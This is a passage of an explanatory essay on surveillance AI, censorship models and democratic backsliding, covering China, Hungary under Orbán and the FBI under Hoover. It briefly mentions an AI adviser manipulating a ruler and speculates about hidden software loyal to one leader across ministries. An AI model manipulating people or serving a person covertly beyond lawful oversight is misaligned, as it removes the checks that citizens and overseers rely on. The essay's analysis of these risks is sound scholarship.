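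### What the suppliers gained

Beraja and colleagues also followed companies after their first police contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest. Within two years these companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. Companies whose first contract came from a hospital, bank or other non-police buyer in a prefecture with similar unrest gained less. Police suppliers were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large effect because so few Chinese facial recognition companies export.

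One likely reason is that police contracts give companies access to large amounts of video, which they can also use to train products for shops and offices. Unrest therefore leads the police to buy more technology, and those purchases improve what they buy next. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression. They counted products, most of which were probably small advances, and could not tell whether facial recognition drew talent away from other kinds of AI.

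Economists have usually expected autocracy to hold back innovation. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz agree in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) that it generally does, because censorship restricts the flow of ideas, but they think surveillance data can partly make up for this in AI. This advantage may be smaller for language models, which learn mostly from text, than for facial recognition.

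### More arrests and less welfare

A ruler who can't tell committed opponents from people who are merely annoyed has to keep everyone fairly content, for example by paying for welfare and clinics. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, argues that surveillance lets him arrest the committed opponents and spend less on everyone else.

Xu tested this on the Golden Shield, a police surveillance project that China's central government approved in 2001. Its first phase connected population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. When someone blacklisted for petitioning the government booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip.

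About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. County governments in the early group then spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security than the others. The two figures come from methods that tend to err in opposite directions, so the true effect probably lies between them. Xu also estimated that the early counties each spent about 29 million yuan more on security and 31 million yuan less on welfare than they would have without the system. Their welfare spending still grew, but more slowly.

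The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Political arrests there nearly doubled, rising by about 0.1 per county per year against an average of 0.13. The increase is only about 60 people a year across all the pilot counties, which fits Xu's idea that the police were choosing their targets. The result held without Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where repression is heaviest.

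By 2017 the pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than the others. Perhaps the police had already arrested most of the activists, or activists had learned to hide, but Xu's data can't show why. The list of prisoners comes from a US government commission and includes only cases that became known. The police ministry had praised the early prefectures, so they may have been keener on policing in other ways. The first phase used databases and scanners with little AI, so the study is about digital surveillance more broadly.

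In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, elites had to choose between giving people money and giving them the vote. Xu's findings suggest that a ruler with good surveillance can give people less of either, even while he still needs their work and taxes.

Surveillance also affects people the police never arrest. In a talk announced in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu reported that digital surveillance deters people from taking part in politics and can spread with little resistance because it is unobtrusive. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance*, found that it also makes people in China more likely to follow everyday rules, but that this effect fades as they get used to being watched and reconsider the risk of disobeying.

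### Sales to other governments

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of them and American companies 215. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell this technology to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies, compared with its other advanced exports. American sales showed no such pattern.

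Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised the chance of such a deal that year by 7 to 10 percentage points. They bought more Chinese weapons in those years too, but not more American surveillance AI.

Governments that bought a lot of Chinese facial recognition technology during unrest also tended to have less fair elections afterwards. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that the technology caused this, since a government that decides to tighten control may both buy cameras and harass the opposition. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought heavily from China during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With only six such changes, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about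 11% of the time.

The list relies on deals that companies announced or journalists reported, so it misses secret ones. IBM, Microsoft and Google, three of the 23 American companies on the list, have restricted their own sales, starting with Microsoft in 2018. But the pattern was similar before 2018, so these restrictions don't explain why autocracies buy from China.

### Language models in censorship and policing

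In the early 2010s, thousands of party and police employees still did most of China's censorship manually, according to Karpa and colleagues. Older software could search for banned words, but people got around it with puns and allusions. A language model can analyze the meaning of a whole post.

TechCrunch reported in March 2025 on a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model that flags sensitive Chinese posts. The topics included corruption, labour disputes, Taiwan and political satire. The latest entries were from December 2024, and it was unclear who had built the system.

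In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to help write and fix code for a tool meant to report on protests in the West to Chinese security services. The tool, which seemed to run on an open model that anyone can download, searched social media for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that another user had asked for help planning a system to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. OpenAI sees only what people ask its own models, so these cases show what some people wanted to build, but not how well such tools worked or how common they are.

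No study seems to have tracked who bought language models and what happened to unrest afterwards, as *AI-tocracy* did for facial recognition. Such a study would be harder to do because a police department can add a language model to software it already owns without signing a new contract.

### Does AI make dictators stronger?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that AI could remove a weakness of dictatorship. Soviet planners gathered more information in Moscow than they could process, and made worse decisions than the many American firms and individuals deciding for themselves. Machine learning often improves with more data, so a government that collects everything in one place might now have an advantage. In *Nexus* (2024), Harari added that dictators also have reason to fear AI, because a system advising an all-powerful ruler would need to manipulate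 only one person.

In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace responded to this kind of argument by suggesting that AI may feed a dictator's own assumptions back to him. Democratic leaders learn about their mistakes from elections, courts and newspapers, but a dictator who has suppressed them has to rely on data from his own officials. For example, suppose two towns have equally many dissidents, but the police assign 60% of their officers to one of them. They will make about 60% of their arrests there, and software that learns from arrests will recommend the same split next year. A better model won't correct this unless someone collects different data.

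The political scientist Eddie Yang found a related problem in censorship. In an abstract that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes* (2023), Yang argues that people under repression hide what they think, which leaves AI with less to learn from. In an experiment with Chinese data, AI censored less accurately where past censorship and repression had been greater. Farrell reported in Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) that training the model on more censored posts hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which China's censors don't control, improved it a lot.

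Yang wrote in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data would not be enough to solve this problem. That now looks too pessimistic for the task of recognising forbidden posts. Language models learn from text from around the world, including the kind of uncensored text that helped in Yang's experiment. They can also often interpret a new pun from a short explanation, whereas older software needed many labelled examples. Carnegie Endowment (2026) still considers self-censorship and coded language a serious obstacle because users keep inventing new expressions, but this probably delays censorship more than it prevents it.

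Better models can't solve the other half of Yang's problem. People may not write down what they think at all, so the hidden preferences Kuran described would also be hidden from AI.

In Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu's model, from *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021), technology that makes it easier to stop opponents from organising leads governments to use more preventive repression. As a simplified example, suppose a ruler thinks there is a 10% chance of an uprising that would do him 100 units of harm, and that preventive arrests would do him 4 units of harm through their expense and the public anger they cause. If the police can find a quarter of the organisers and this cuts the risk by a quarter, the arrests reduce his expected harm by 2.5 units, which is less than 4, so he doesn't order them. If software helps the police find three quarters of the organisers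 and this cuts the risk by three quarters, the reduction is 7.5 units, so he orders the arrests.

Opponents might respond by giving up. If that halved the risk of an uprising, the arrests would save only 3.75 and the ruler could stop making them. Few arrests can therefore mean that repression is working, which is one way to read Xu's figures for 2017.

The evidence supports Dragu and Lupu's argument better than Harari's. The Chinese studies suggest that surveillance technology helps police prevent protests and choose whom to arrest, and neither task requires understanding a whole society. Neither study tested whether AI helps a central government make better decisions. Farrell, Newman and Wallace's argument is also largely untested, and East Germany's leaders ignored accurate warnings even without AI. China's government has tried to limit the problem by tolerating some online criticism, which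 helps it monitor local officials, but it deletes posts that might lead to collective action.

AI could also help a ruler manage his subordinates. Feldstein's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* lists this among AI's advantages for autocrats, along with lower costs. Xu suggests that preventing protests early makes rulers less dependent on the army, and so less exposed to coups. If so, surveillance would ease both of Svolik's problems of dictatorship. A ruler could then become harder to remove without getting better at noticing his mistakes, which would be worse than what either Harari or his critics describe.

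### Export rules

In 2019 the United States restricted American sales to several Chinese surveillance companies, including Hikvision, SenseTime and Megvii, because of abuses in Xinjiang. Since 2021, European Union rules have required exporters who know that a surveillance product is meant for internal repression to notify the authorities, who can then require a licence.

These rules can stop companies in democracies from taking part in repression, but they can't do much about buyers who turn to China instead, or about open models, which people can copy freely once released. The Brookings version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* recommends regulating AI trade like trade in other products that harm people outside the deal. Since autocracies tend to buy in years of unrest, one practical step would be to check orders especially carefully when the buyer is facing protests.

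### Purchases by democracies

Democracies buy surveillance AI too. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and a police data platform in China. They found features that help authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, though they had expected these features to differ greatly between the two. The features included combining government databases for police use, gaps in regulation, and staff who did not follow the rules for human oversight. They chose systems with enough public information in English, so the study can't show how common these problems are.

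Police contracts in China also helped suppliers develop products for other customers. Police in a democracy could limit this by forbidding their suppliers to train other products on police footage. They could also require a record of every search, so that outside auditors could check whether officers had searched for journalists or political opponents.

### Limits on bulk analysis

Many privacy rules are about collecting data. The Chinese results suggest that analyzing data deserves at least as much attention, because cameras reduced unrest only when combined with facial recognition. A city that already has cameras could gain much of this power through a software update, without any public debate about new equipment.

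Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has allowed police to use live facial recognition in public places only for certain purposes, such as finding missing people or preventing terrorist attacks. Police normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority. The rules are looser for searching recorded footage, although police could use such searches to identify a whole crowd the day after a protest. The act also exempts AI used for national security.

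Similar limits should apply to analysing text with language models. An agency that may lawfully hold millions of messages should need separate permission to have software summarise everyone's political views, even if no official reads the messages. Enforcing such a rule would depend on judges and regulators whom the government can't easily replace.

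## Hungary after 2010 and the removal of checks by an elected leader

Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary used votes in parliament to replace many of the judges and regulators who could have stopped it. Political scientists call this executive aggrandisement, the step-by-step removal of checks by an elected leader, mostly by legal means. Orbán governed this way for sixteen years without needing the army, then lost an election in April 2026.

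### What Fidesz did with two thirds of the seats

In April 2010 Orbán's party, Fidesz, and a small Christian Democratic ally won 52.7% of the party-list vote and 263 of 386 seats, or 68%. BTI's *Country Report 2026* (2026) attributes the victory to widespread anger at the previous government, in a country hit hard by the 2008 financial crisis. Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and two thirds of its members could change any part of the constitution. A 1995 amendment required four fifths of members to agree on how to draft a new constitution, so that no party could easily write one alone. But a two-thirds vote was enough to repeal that amendment, and Fidesz repealed it in 2010.

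The Constitutional Court was the main obstacle to Fidesz. Until 2010, a committee with one member from each party in parliament nominated the court's judges. Fidesz then gave itself a majority on the committee. When the court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on severance pay in autumn 2010, parliament took away the court's power to review most tax and budget laws. In 2011 parliament raised the number of judges from 11 to 15, and by 2013 Fidesz had chosen most of them.

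Fidesz introduced a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, in March 2011 and passed it about five weeks later without the support of any opposition party. Parliament also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62. About 270 judges, roughly a tenth of them all, had to leave within a year, including many court presidents. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in November 2012 that this was unlawful age discrimination. The judges could then come back or take compensation, but someone else now had many of the former court presidents' old jobs.

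The chief justice, András Baka, lost his post three years early when parliament renamed the Supreme Court and required its president to have five years' experience as a judge in Hungary. Baka's seventeen years as a judge at the European Court of Human Rights did not count toward this requirement.

A new election law cut parliament to 199 seats and increased the winning party's advantage. Hungarians vote for a constituency member and for a party list. Under the old rules, votes for losing constituency candidates were added to their parties' lists as compensation. The new law keeps this rule and also adds the votes that a winning candidate didn't need for victory to that candidate's party list. If the winner gets 25,000 votes and the runner-up 20,000, the runner-up's party adds 20,000 votes to its list and the winner's party adds 4,999. The table shows what the winning party received.

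| Election | Winner | Share of list votes | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (old rules) | Fidesz | 52.7% | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 71% |

In November 2018, businessmen close to the government gave more than 400 newspapers, websites and broadcasters to a single body, the Central European Press and Media Foundation. The competition authority would normally have examined such a merger, but the government exempted this one by declaring it of national strategic importance.

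### Lawful steps

In 2013, Kim Lane Scheppele, a sociologist of law at Princeton, called the result a "Frankenstate" because each part of the system resembled something in a respectable democracy, but the combination was dangerous. International monitors who went through a checklist one law at a time therefore found little to condemn. For example, Germany's parliament also elects constitutional judges by a two-thirds majority. No German party has that many seats, so rivals must agree on candidates. In Hungary, one party held two thirds of the seats, so the same rule let it choose the judges alone.

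Most of the steps were legal under Hungarian law, which Fidesz could rewrite whenever it needed to. European courts ruled against several of them, including Baka's removal, but usually too late to reinstate the people who had lost their posts.

This makes it hard for officials to resist. A clerk who processes a judge's retirement papers is applying a valid statute, so it is harder for the clerk to see that something is wrong than for a colonel ordered to storm parliament. There is also no single day on which all the clerks would expect each other to refuse.

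### Is executive aggrandisement spreading?

The political scientist Nancy Bermeo argued in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) that elected leaders who weaken checks one by one had become the more common threat to democracy. Open coups, presidents suspending the constitution outright and crude fraud on election day had all become rarer since the Cold War, she wrote. She used counts as evidence for the decline in coups, but relied mostly on cases such as Turkey and Ecuador for the rise in this gradual weakening of checks.

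V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate countries on hundreds of questions. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) cites 42 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2023. In its March 2025 report, V-Dem counted 45 such countries in 2024 and 19 that were becoming more democratic. V-Dem had classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy, a state that holds real elections on unfair terms, since 2018.

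Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned whether democracy was declining worldwide in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They used facts that need little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists are in prison. On these measures they found little sign of global decline over the previous decade. They suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because of news about backsliding, and so rated similar conduct more harshly. V-Dem's researchers replied that they had found little evidence of this, and that objective measures miss subtle changes.

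Hungary supports V-Dem's second point. It held its elections on time, had no term limit for Orbán to evade, and didn't jail large numbers of journalists. On objective measures, three Fidesz victories in a row would look much the same as three victories by a popular government in a healthy democracy. But the failure of these measures in one country doesn't show that the experts' ratings are accurate worldwide, and Little and Meng did not deny that some countries had declined. The evidence that methods have shifted from coups to legal steps is stronger than the evidence for how far democracy has declined overall.

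### The election of April 2026

On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, and Fidesz and its ally won 52. Turnout was a record 79.56%, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026). Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points out that the shares of votes and seats were almost the reverse of those in 2022, when Fidesz won.

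The election was far from fair. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), a report for the Council of Europe's assembly, describes misuse of public money, slanted media, and constituency boundaries that parliament redrew in 2024 without independent advice. Members chosen by Fidesz and its ally dominated the election commission.

But some checks had survived. Candidates could campaign freely, according to OSCE PA's *Hungary's parliamentary elections* (2026). ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings* (2026) reports confidence in the register of voters living in Hungary, though not in the postal register for those abroad. Independent journalists and civil society groups were still working, under pressure. Parties could also place their own people on polling station commissions, so to falsify the count, Fidesz would have had to fool or recruit many people at thousands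 of polling stations.

It also mattered that inflation and poor public services had damaged Orbán's reputation for competence, and that the opposition had mostly united behind one party. Végh (2026) argues in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* that electoral autocracies are more vulnerable than they look when opponents adapt, coordinate and are ready for a moment of weakness. Scheppele agrees that the discipline of Magyar's campaign was decisive, and adds in *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (2026) that Magyar turned Orbán's own rigged system against him.

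### Undoing sixteen years

If the three parties that entered parliament had won seats in proportion to their votes, Tisza would have had about 109, enough to govern but 24 short of two thirds. Magyar would then have faced a president who could send his laws to a Constitutional Court that Fidesz had filled, and an election commission whose members had terms until 2031. A Budget Council with Fidesz appointees could have blocked his budget, and the president can dissolve parliament if it fails to pass one by the end of March.

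Magyar could reverse Orbán's changes largely because Orbán had written an election law that rewards any large winner. Reversing them after a narrow victory would have been harder, and Hungary provides no evidence of whether it would have been possible.

Restoring democracy was not simple even with a two-thirds majority, and Scheppele warned in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* that many officials with a veto were still in place. Magyar's government took office in May, suspended public television and radio news, and closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which critics saw as a tool for intimidating them. When President Tamás Sulyok, a Fidesz choice, refused Magyar's request to resign, parliament passed the 17th Amendment to the Fundamental Law on 13 July, which ended his term. ABC News' *Hungary's president signs a constitutional amendment ending his term* (2026) reports that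 Sulyok signed the amendment on the last day allowed and called it proof that the new majority had trampled on the rule of law. In August parliament elected Baka, the chief justice whom Orbán had removed, as president by 140 votes to 6, with Fidesz boycotting the vote.

The amendment also brought back a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed four of the fifteen. Gondola's *A Velencei Bizottság vizsgálja a Tisza-kormány joggyakorlatát* (2026) describes a complaint in which Fidesz says the number was five.

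McCarthy (2026), in the Heritage Foundation paper *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty*, argues that voters gave Magyar no licence to dismantle checks. Heritage is sympathetic to Orbán, but some of his opponents have similar concerns. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), lawyers for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, think that Sulyok's conduct could justify removing him, but that the government gave the public only five days to comment and hardly explained itself. They are most critical of a new rule that bars anyone who has served twelve years in parliament from standing again. The rule mainly affects the opposition, since Tisza is a new party.

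In Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026), Nóra Chronowski defends the president's removal as exceptional, temporary and meant to restore the rule of law. Fidesz had ended the terms of the chief justice and the data protection commissioner in much the same way, and European courts ruled against it both times. Chronowski's distinction is reasonable, but it depends on Hungarians trusting the purposes of a majority that nobody inside the country can block. Sereg's *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (2026) reports that the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, planned to adopt its opinion on 11–12 December.

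In *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains*, Szelényi describes a choice among three conflicting goals: undoing the damage quickly, governing democratically and keeping strictly to the constitution. Scheppele told ECPS, in *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary*, that the election law has to change. Changing it may be the best test of Magyar's intentions, because his own party would lose seats.

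A study cited by von Knebel found that only a fifth of democracies that started to become more autocratic avoided breakdown. *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), by Marina Nord and colleagues, found that 52% of all such declines since 1900 later turned around, as did 73% of those in the past thirty years. Both findings can be true because a democracy can break down and later recover, as Hungary may be doing. The recoveries that Nord and colleagues counted all happened in states staffed by people rather than AI.

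### Legal powers without the staff to use them

Orbán had largely finished removing checks on his power before capable language models existed, so claims about how AI would have helped him are predictions. One prediction is that governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff, and that cheap AI labour would let them use all of them.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police ban the Budapest Pride march, fine attendees up to 200,000 forints (over $500) and identify them with facial recognition. More than 100,000 people marched that June anyway, and police later said they would not fine them. If each case took two hours, fining 100,000 people would have occupied about 115 officers full-time for a year. Software that matched the faces, wrote the notices and answered the appeals could have reduced the work to a few people checking samples.

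The police probably held back less because of staffing than because fining so many voters less than a year before an election would have been very unpopular. AI would have made more difference to less visible work, such as auditing every charity that criticised the government. The Sovereignty Protection Office had a broad mandate to investigate foreign influence but could examine only a limited number of groups.

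### Finding gaps in the constitution

AI might also give a leader excellent legal advice. A system that had read every statute and judgment could search for weak points, such as the four-fifths rule that a two-thirds majority could repeal, or for a job requirement that the sitting chief justice does not meet.

Fidesz found legal ways to remove checks on its power without using AI. József Szájer, a Fidesz member of the European Parliament, led the drafting of the constitution and said he had written it partly on his iPad. A few clever lawyers were enough, because the party had the votes to pass whatever they wrote. Legal advice would be more useful to a leader with a bare majority. Poland's Law and Justice party, in power from 2015 to 2023, never had enough seats to amend the constitution. It broke the rules openly, for example by refusing to publish court judgments, which gave its opponents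 a clear violation to protest against. With good AI advice, the party might have found a less visible way around the rules.

### Replacing officials who object

Orbán's government could retire 270 judges in a year, but it then needed lawyers willing to replace them, and those lawyers might not stay loyal. In 2025, after fifteen years of Fidesz appointments, an amendment that made it easier for loyalists to enter the judiciary still set off dissent among judges and court staff, according to ConstitutionNet's *Hungary's 14th Constitutional Amendment* (2025). With AI, a government could leave some posts empty and have its most dependable judges sign rulings drafted by software. It could do the same with prosecutors and tax inspectors.

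Péter Magyar, who did Orbán the most harm, had been an insider. He had worked for state bodies and had been married to the justice minister, Judit Varga. In February 2024 it emerged that the president, Katalin Novák, had pardoned a man who helped cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. Novák resigned, Varga left politics because she had countersigned the pardon, and Magyar publicly broke with Fidesz. He then released a recording in which Varga described how government aides had interfered with documents in a corruption case.

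If AI assistants had done the clerks' work, fewer people would have had a chance to learn such things. But Magyar knew them through his marriage and his social circle, so to be safe from defectors like him, Orbán would have had to govern without a political elite. Replacing clerks is much easier, and would mainly remove the smaller leaks and delays that inquiries often depend on.

### Propaganda and selective prosecution

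AI could have made the media foundation's work easier, because a government could partly replace the editors and reporters at its outlets with software that writes a different message for every voter. Hispán's report describes the use of AI to discredit Fidesz's opponents in the 2026 campaign, but the party still lost by almost fifteen points. Its defeat shows that a party with AI propaganda and control of most of the media can still lose when voters are unhappy with prices and hospitals. One election can't show that AI propaganda is weak, because Fidesz might have done worse without it.

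Selective prosecution involves protecting allies and finding charges against opponents. AI would add little to protecting allies, because prosecutors only have to leave a file closed. Finding charges takes a lot of labour, and AI could search the tax returns, contracts and old posts of every opposition candidate. Hungarian prosecutors pursued Magyar over several minor matters, including a claim that he had thrown a man's phone into the Danube. He was a member of the European Parliament, which refused in October 2025 to lift his immunity, but most opposition candidates would have no immunity.

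### Six systems already in use

*From Democracies to Autocracies* also gives some evidence about the claim on unused powers. Sania and colleagues followed each of their six systems through ten stages, from the first idea through purchase and testing to oversight. At each stage they looked for features that helped with any of six authoritarian practices, such as weakening accountability or punishing people before they act. They used public documents, audits and investigative journalism. Besides Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras in the United States, the British facial recognition vans and the police platform in Xinjiang, they studied:

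- SlimmeCheck, which looked for welfare fraud in Amsterdam
- Lavender, which the Israeli army used to pick out targets in Gaza
- Sfera, which lets passengers on the Moscow metro pay with their faces

Sfera is closest to the Hungarian pattern. The city introduced it as a convenience, and by 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 people for protesting. They arrested some people before public holidays, when those people had not yet done anything.

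Safeguards often did little in practice. American police had to record why they searched Flock's data, but many gave reasons too vague to audit. Journalists reported that Israeli analysts spent about 20 seconds checking each of Lavender's targets. Amsterdam was the only place where officials formally scrapped a system, SlimmeCheck, after audits found it was biased.

Hungary wasn't among the six countries. The study also looked only for features that help authoritarian practices and left features that restrain them for later work, so it can't show which are stronger. It does suggest that this danger can arise before AI becomes much more capable, since some of these systems are simple. The one in Xinjiang used basic rules to decide whom to detain.

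### Can opponents use the same tools?

Courts, legislators and opposition parties can also use AI, and in some respects they may gain more from it than a government that already has thousands of lawyers. According to Hispán's report, Hungarian election authorities rejected many complaints without considering their substance, because of very short deadlines, strict formal requirements and demands for detailed legal argument. A volunteer with a good AI system could meet all these requirements in an evening. AI could also help journalists check every public contract for overpricing, and help judges with a backlog rule on a law before it does harm.

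Better arguments do not help opponents whose problem is a lack of authority. Hungarian law let only an "affected party" appeal, so an outside group had no standing, however strong its case. In several cases the country's highest ordinary court reportedly found that public broadcasters had broken the rules, and the Constitutional Court, whose membership would not have changed in response to better arguments, then annulled the judgments.

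It also fails when the government controls the information. AI can't find fraud in contracts that a ministry keeps secret, while the ministry can search everyone's tax records. And it fails if only officials have much stronger systems, or if they can make AI companies refuse to serve the opposition. Equal tools help most in the first year or two, while there are still independent judges to persuade.

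### Protecting checks before a landslide

Hungary's safeguards failed together because a two-thirds majority in parliament could remove all of them. Sweden requires two parliaments to approve a constitutional change, with an election in between. Under that rule, Fidesz would have had to win the 2014 election before adopting the constitution it proposed in 2011. Limits on AI in government need similar protection, because parliament could otherwise repeal them as soon as the government wanted to use the software. For instance, a rule could prevent an agency from automating fines or audits without the consent of a body that the governing party doesn't control.

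Records of what government AI systems do should be kept outside the ministries that use them. Hungarians kept their confidence in the voter register and the vote count partly because members of rival parties sat in the polling stations. If an AI system decides whom to audit, inspectors from rival parties could similarly have the right to see its instructions and a sample of its cases.

It also matters whether such systems obey an office or a person. Software that follows the lawful instructions of whoever is prime minister would have helped Orbán for sixteen years, but unlike Sulyok, it would have started working for Magyar in May 2026. Software built to obey Orbán personally would have been like another entrenched official, but present in every ministry at once, and parliament could not have removed it by amending the constitution if nobody knew it was there.

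## The FBI under Hoover, the Nixon White House and how abuse was curbed

J. Edgar Hoover ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) from 1924 until he died in 1972. He broke the law in secret, unlike Viktor Orbán, who removed checks on his power publicly by changing the law. President Richard Nixon also relied on secrecy, but he lost office about two years after police caught burglars in the Watergate building who were working for his re-election campaign. Much of what historians know about both men's abuses comes from records that the men or their staff made.

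### Where Hoover's power came from

Harlan Fiske Stone, the attorney general who appointed Hoover, warned in 1924 that a secret police "may become a menace to free government". Hoover then ran the bureau for 48 years, under eight presidents. He promoted nearly every senior official in the bureau, while the attorneys general who were supposed to supervise him changed every few years. Federal employees had to retire at 70, but President Lyndon Johnson exempted him.

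Hoover kept the most sensitive files, including some about politicians' private lives, in his own office, outside the bureau's central index. He seldom had to threaten anyone. A friendly FBI official might tell a congressman that agents had come across an embarrassing story and would make sure it went no further. Agents recorded break-ins in memos marked "Do Not File", which they could later destroy without leaving a gap in the index.

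Hoover also had friends in Congress. John Rooney, who chaired the House subcommittee on the bureau's budget, rarely gave him less than he asked for, and Hoover lent agents to the appropriations committee as investigators.

Presidents also found Hoover useful. In 1975 the Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. According to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's let these agencies handle political intelligence. Roosevelt gave the FBI the names of people who had sent telegrams opposing his defence policy. Johnson asked it to check the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in the 1964 election. A president who had accepted such favours would have found it awkward to dismiss Hoover.

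### COINTELPRO and Martin Luther King

From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran covert operations against Americans under the name COINTELPRO, short for counterintelligence program. The operations targeted communists, the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups, Black organisations, and the student left. The Church Committee traced the program partly to the bureau's frustration with Supreme Court rulings that made it harder to act openly against dissidents.

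The FBI's methods were much like the Stasi's decomposition. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired, and falsely labelled members of violent groups as informers. In one letter, they told the leader of a Chicago street gang that the Black Panthers had "a hit out for you", in the hope that he would retaliate. A field office usually proposed each operation in a memo, headquarters approved or rejected it, and the office later reported the results.

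The FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King began as an ordinary security investigation. In 1962 the bureau opened a file on his organisation because it suspected he was taking advice from two communists, according to a House committee report in the National Archives' *JFK Assassination Records*. The New York Review of Books later pointed out that the bureau never substantiated its charges against him.

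In 1963 the FBI's Domestic Intelligence Division called communist attempts to influence the civil rights movement an "obvious failure". Hoover rejected this conclusion, and the division changed its position, though the facts had hardly changed. After the March on Washington that August, it described Martin Luther King Jr. as the most dangerous Black leader in the country. Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on King in October. The bureau also hid microphones in King's hotel rooms, which at that time it could do without asking a judge.

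In late 1964 the FBI mailed King a recording from those microphones with an anonymous note. He and his advisers took the note as a threat to release the tape unless he killed himself. FBI officials also tried to discredit him with churches, universities, foreign leaders and the press. In early 1968, headquarters told field offices that King might become a "messiah" for Black nationalists if he gave up non-violence. The campaign against him continued until his murder later that year.

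Quite a few people outside the FBI knew something about its campaign against King. FBI officials offered material about his private life to reporters, who neither printed it nor exposed the FBI for offering it. Nicholas Katzenbach, the acting attorney general, told Johnson about the offers, but the campaign continued. William Sullivan, who headed the Domestic Intelligence Division, later testified that he had never heard anyone ask whether its operations were legal.

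COINTELPRO complicates the argument that needing many people restrains the powerful. The program depended on agents, typists, supervisors and informers, who did the work for fifteen years. Most saw only a small part of it, many believed in the cause, and anyone who objected would have risked their career under a director who seemed likely to stay indefinitely.

### How it came out

On the night of 8 March 1971, eight antiwar activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took more than a thousand documents. They sent copies to newspapers and to two members of Congress, who both returned theirs to the FBI. The Washington Post published a story about the documents even though the attorney general asked it not to. One memo recommended more interviews with student radicals to convince them "there is an FBI agent behind every mailbox". A routing slip included the word COINTELPRO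 without explanation. Hoover closed the programme of that name in April. Carl Stern, an NBC reporter, sued for documents explaining the word and received the first in December 1973.

Nixon's abuses came out faster. In 1970 he approved a plan for more illegal mail opening and burglary, then withdrew his approval five days later, largely because Hoover objected. The CIA kept opening mail anyway. The White House later formed its own small team of burglars, two of whom helped organise the break-in at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in June 1972. The Washington Post kept the story in the news with help from Mark Felt, the FBI's second-in-command, who secretly talked to one of its reporters.

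In July 1973 a former White House aide, Alexander Butterfield, told Senate investigators that Nixon had been recording his conversations. The special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, demanded some of the tapes. On 20 October Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire Cox. Richardson had promised the Senate to protect the prosecutor's independence, so he refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. Robert Bork, the third in line, carried out the order.

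The resignations in this "Saturday Night Massacre" didn't save Cox, but they showed the public that Nixon's own law officers thought the order was wrong, and Congress began considering impeachment. Within two weeks Cox had a successor, Leon Jaworski, who also demanded tapes. The Supreme Court ruled for Jaworski 8–0 in July 1974. In one recording, made six days after the Watergate arrests, Nixon agreed to use the CIA to obstruct the FBI's investigation. He resigned on 9 August.

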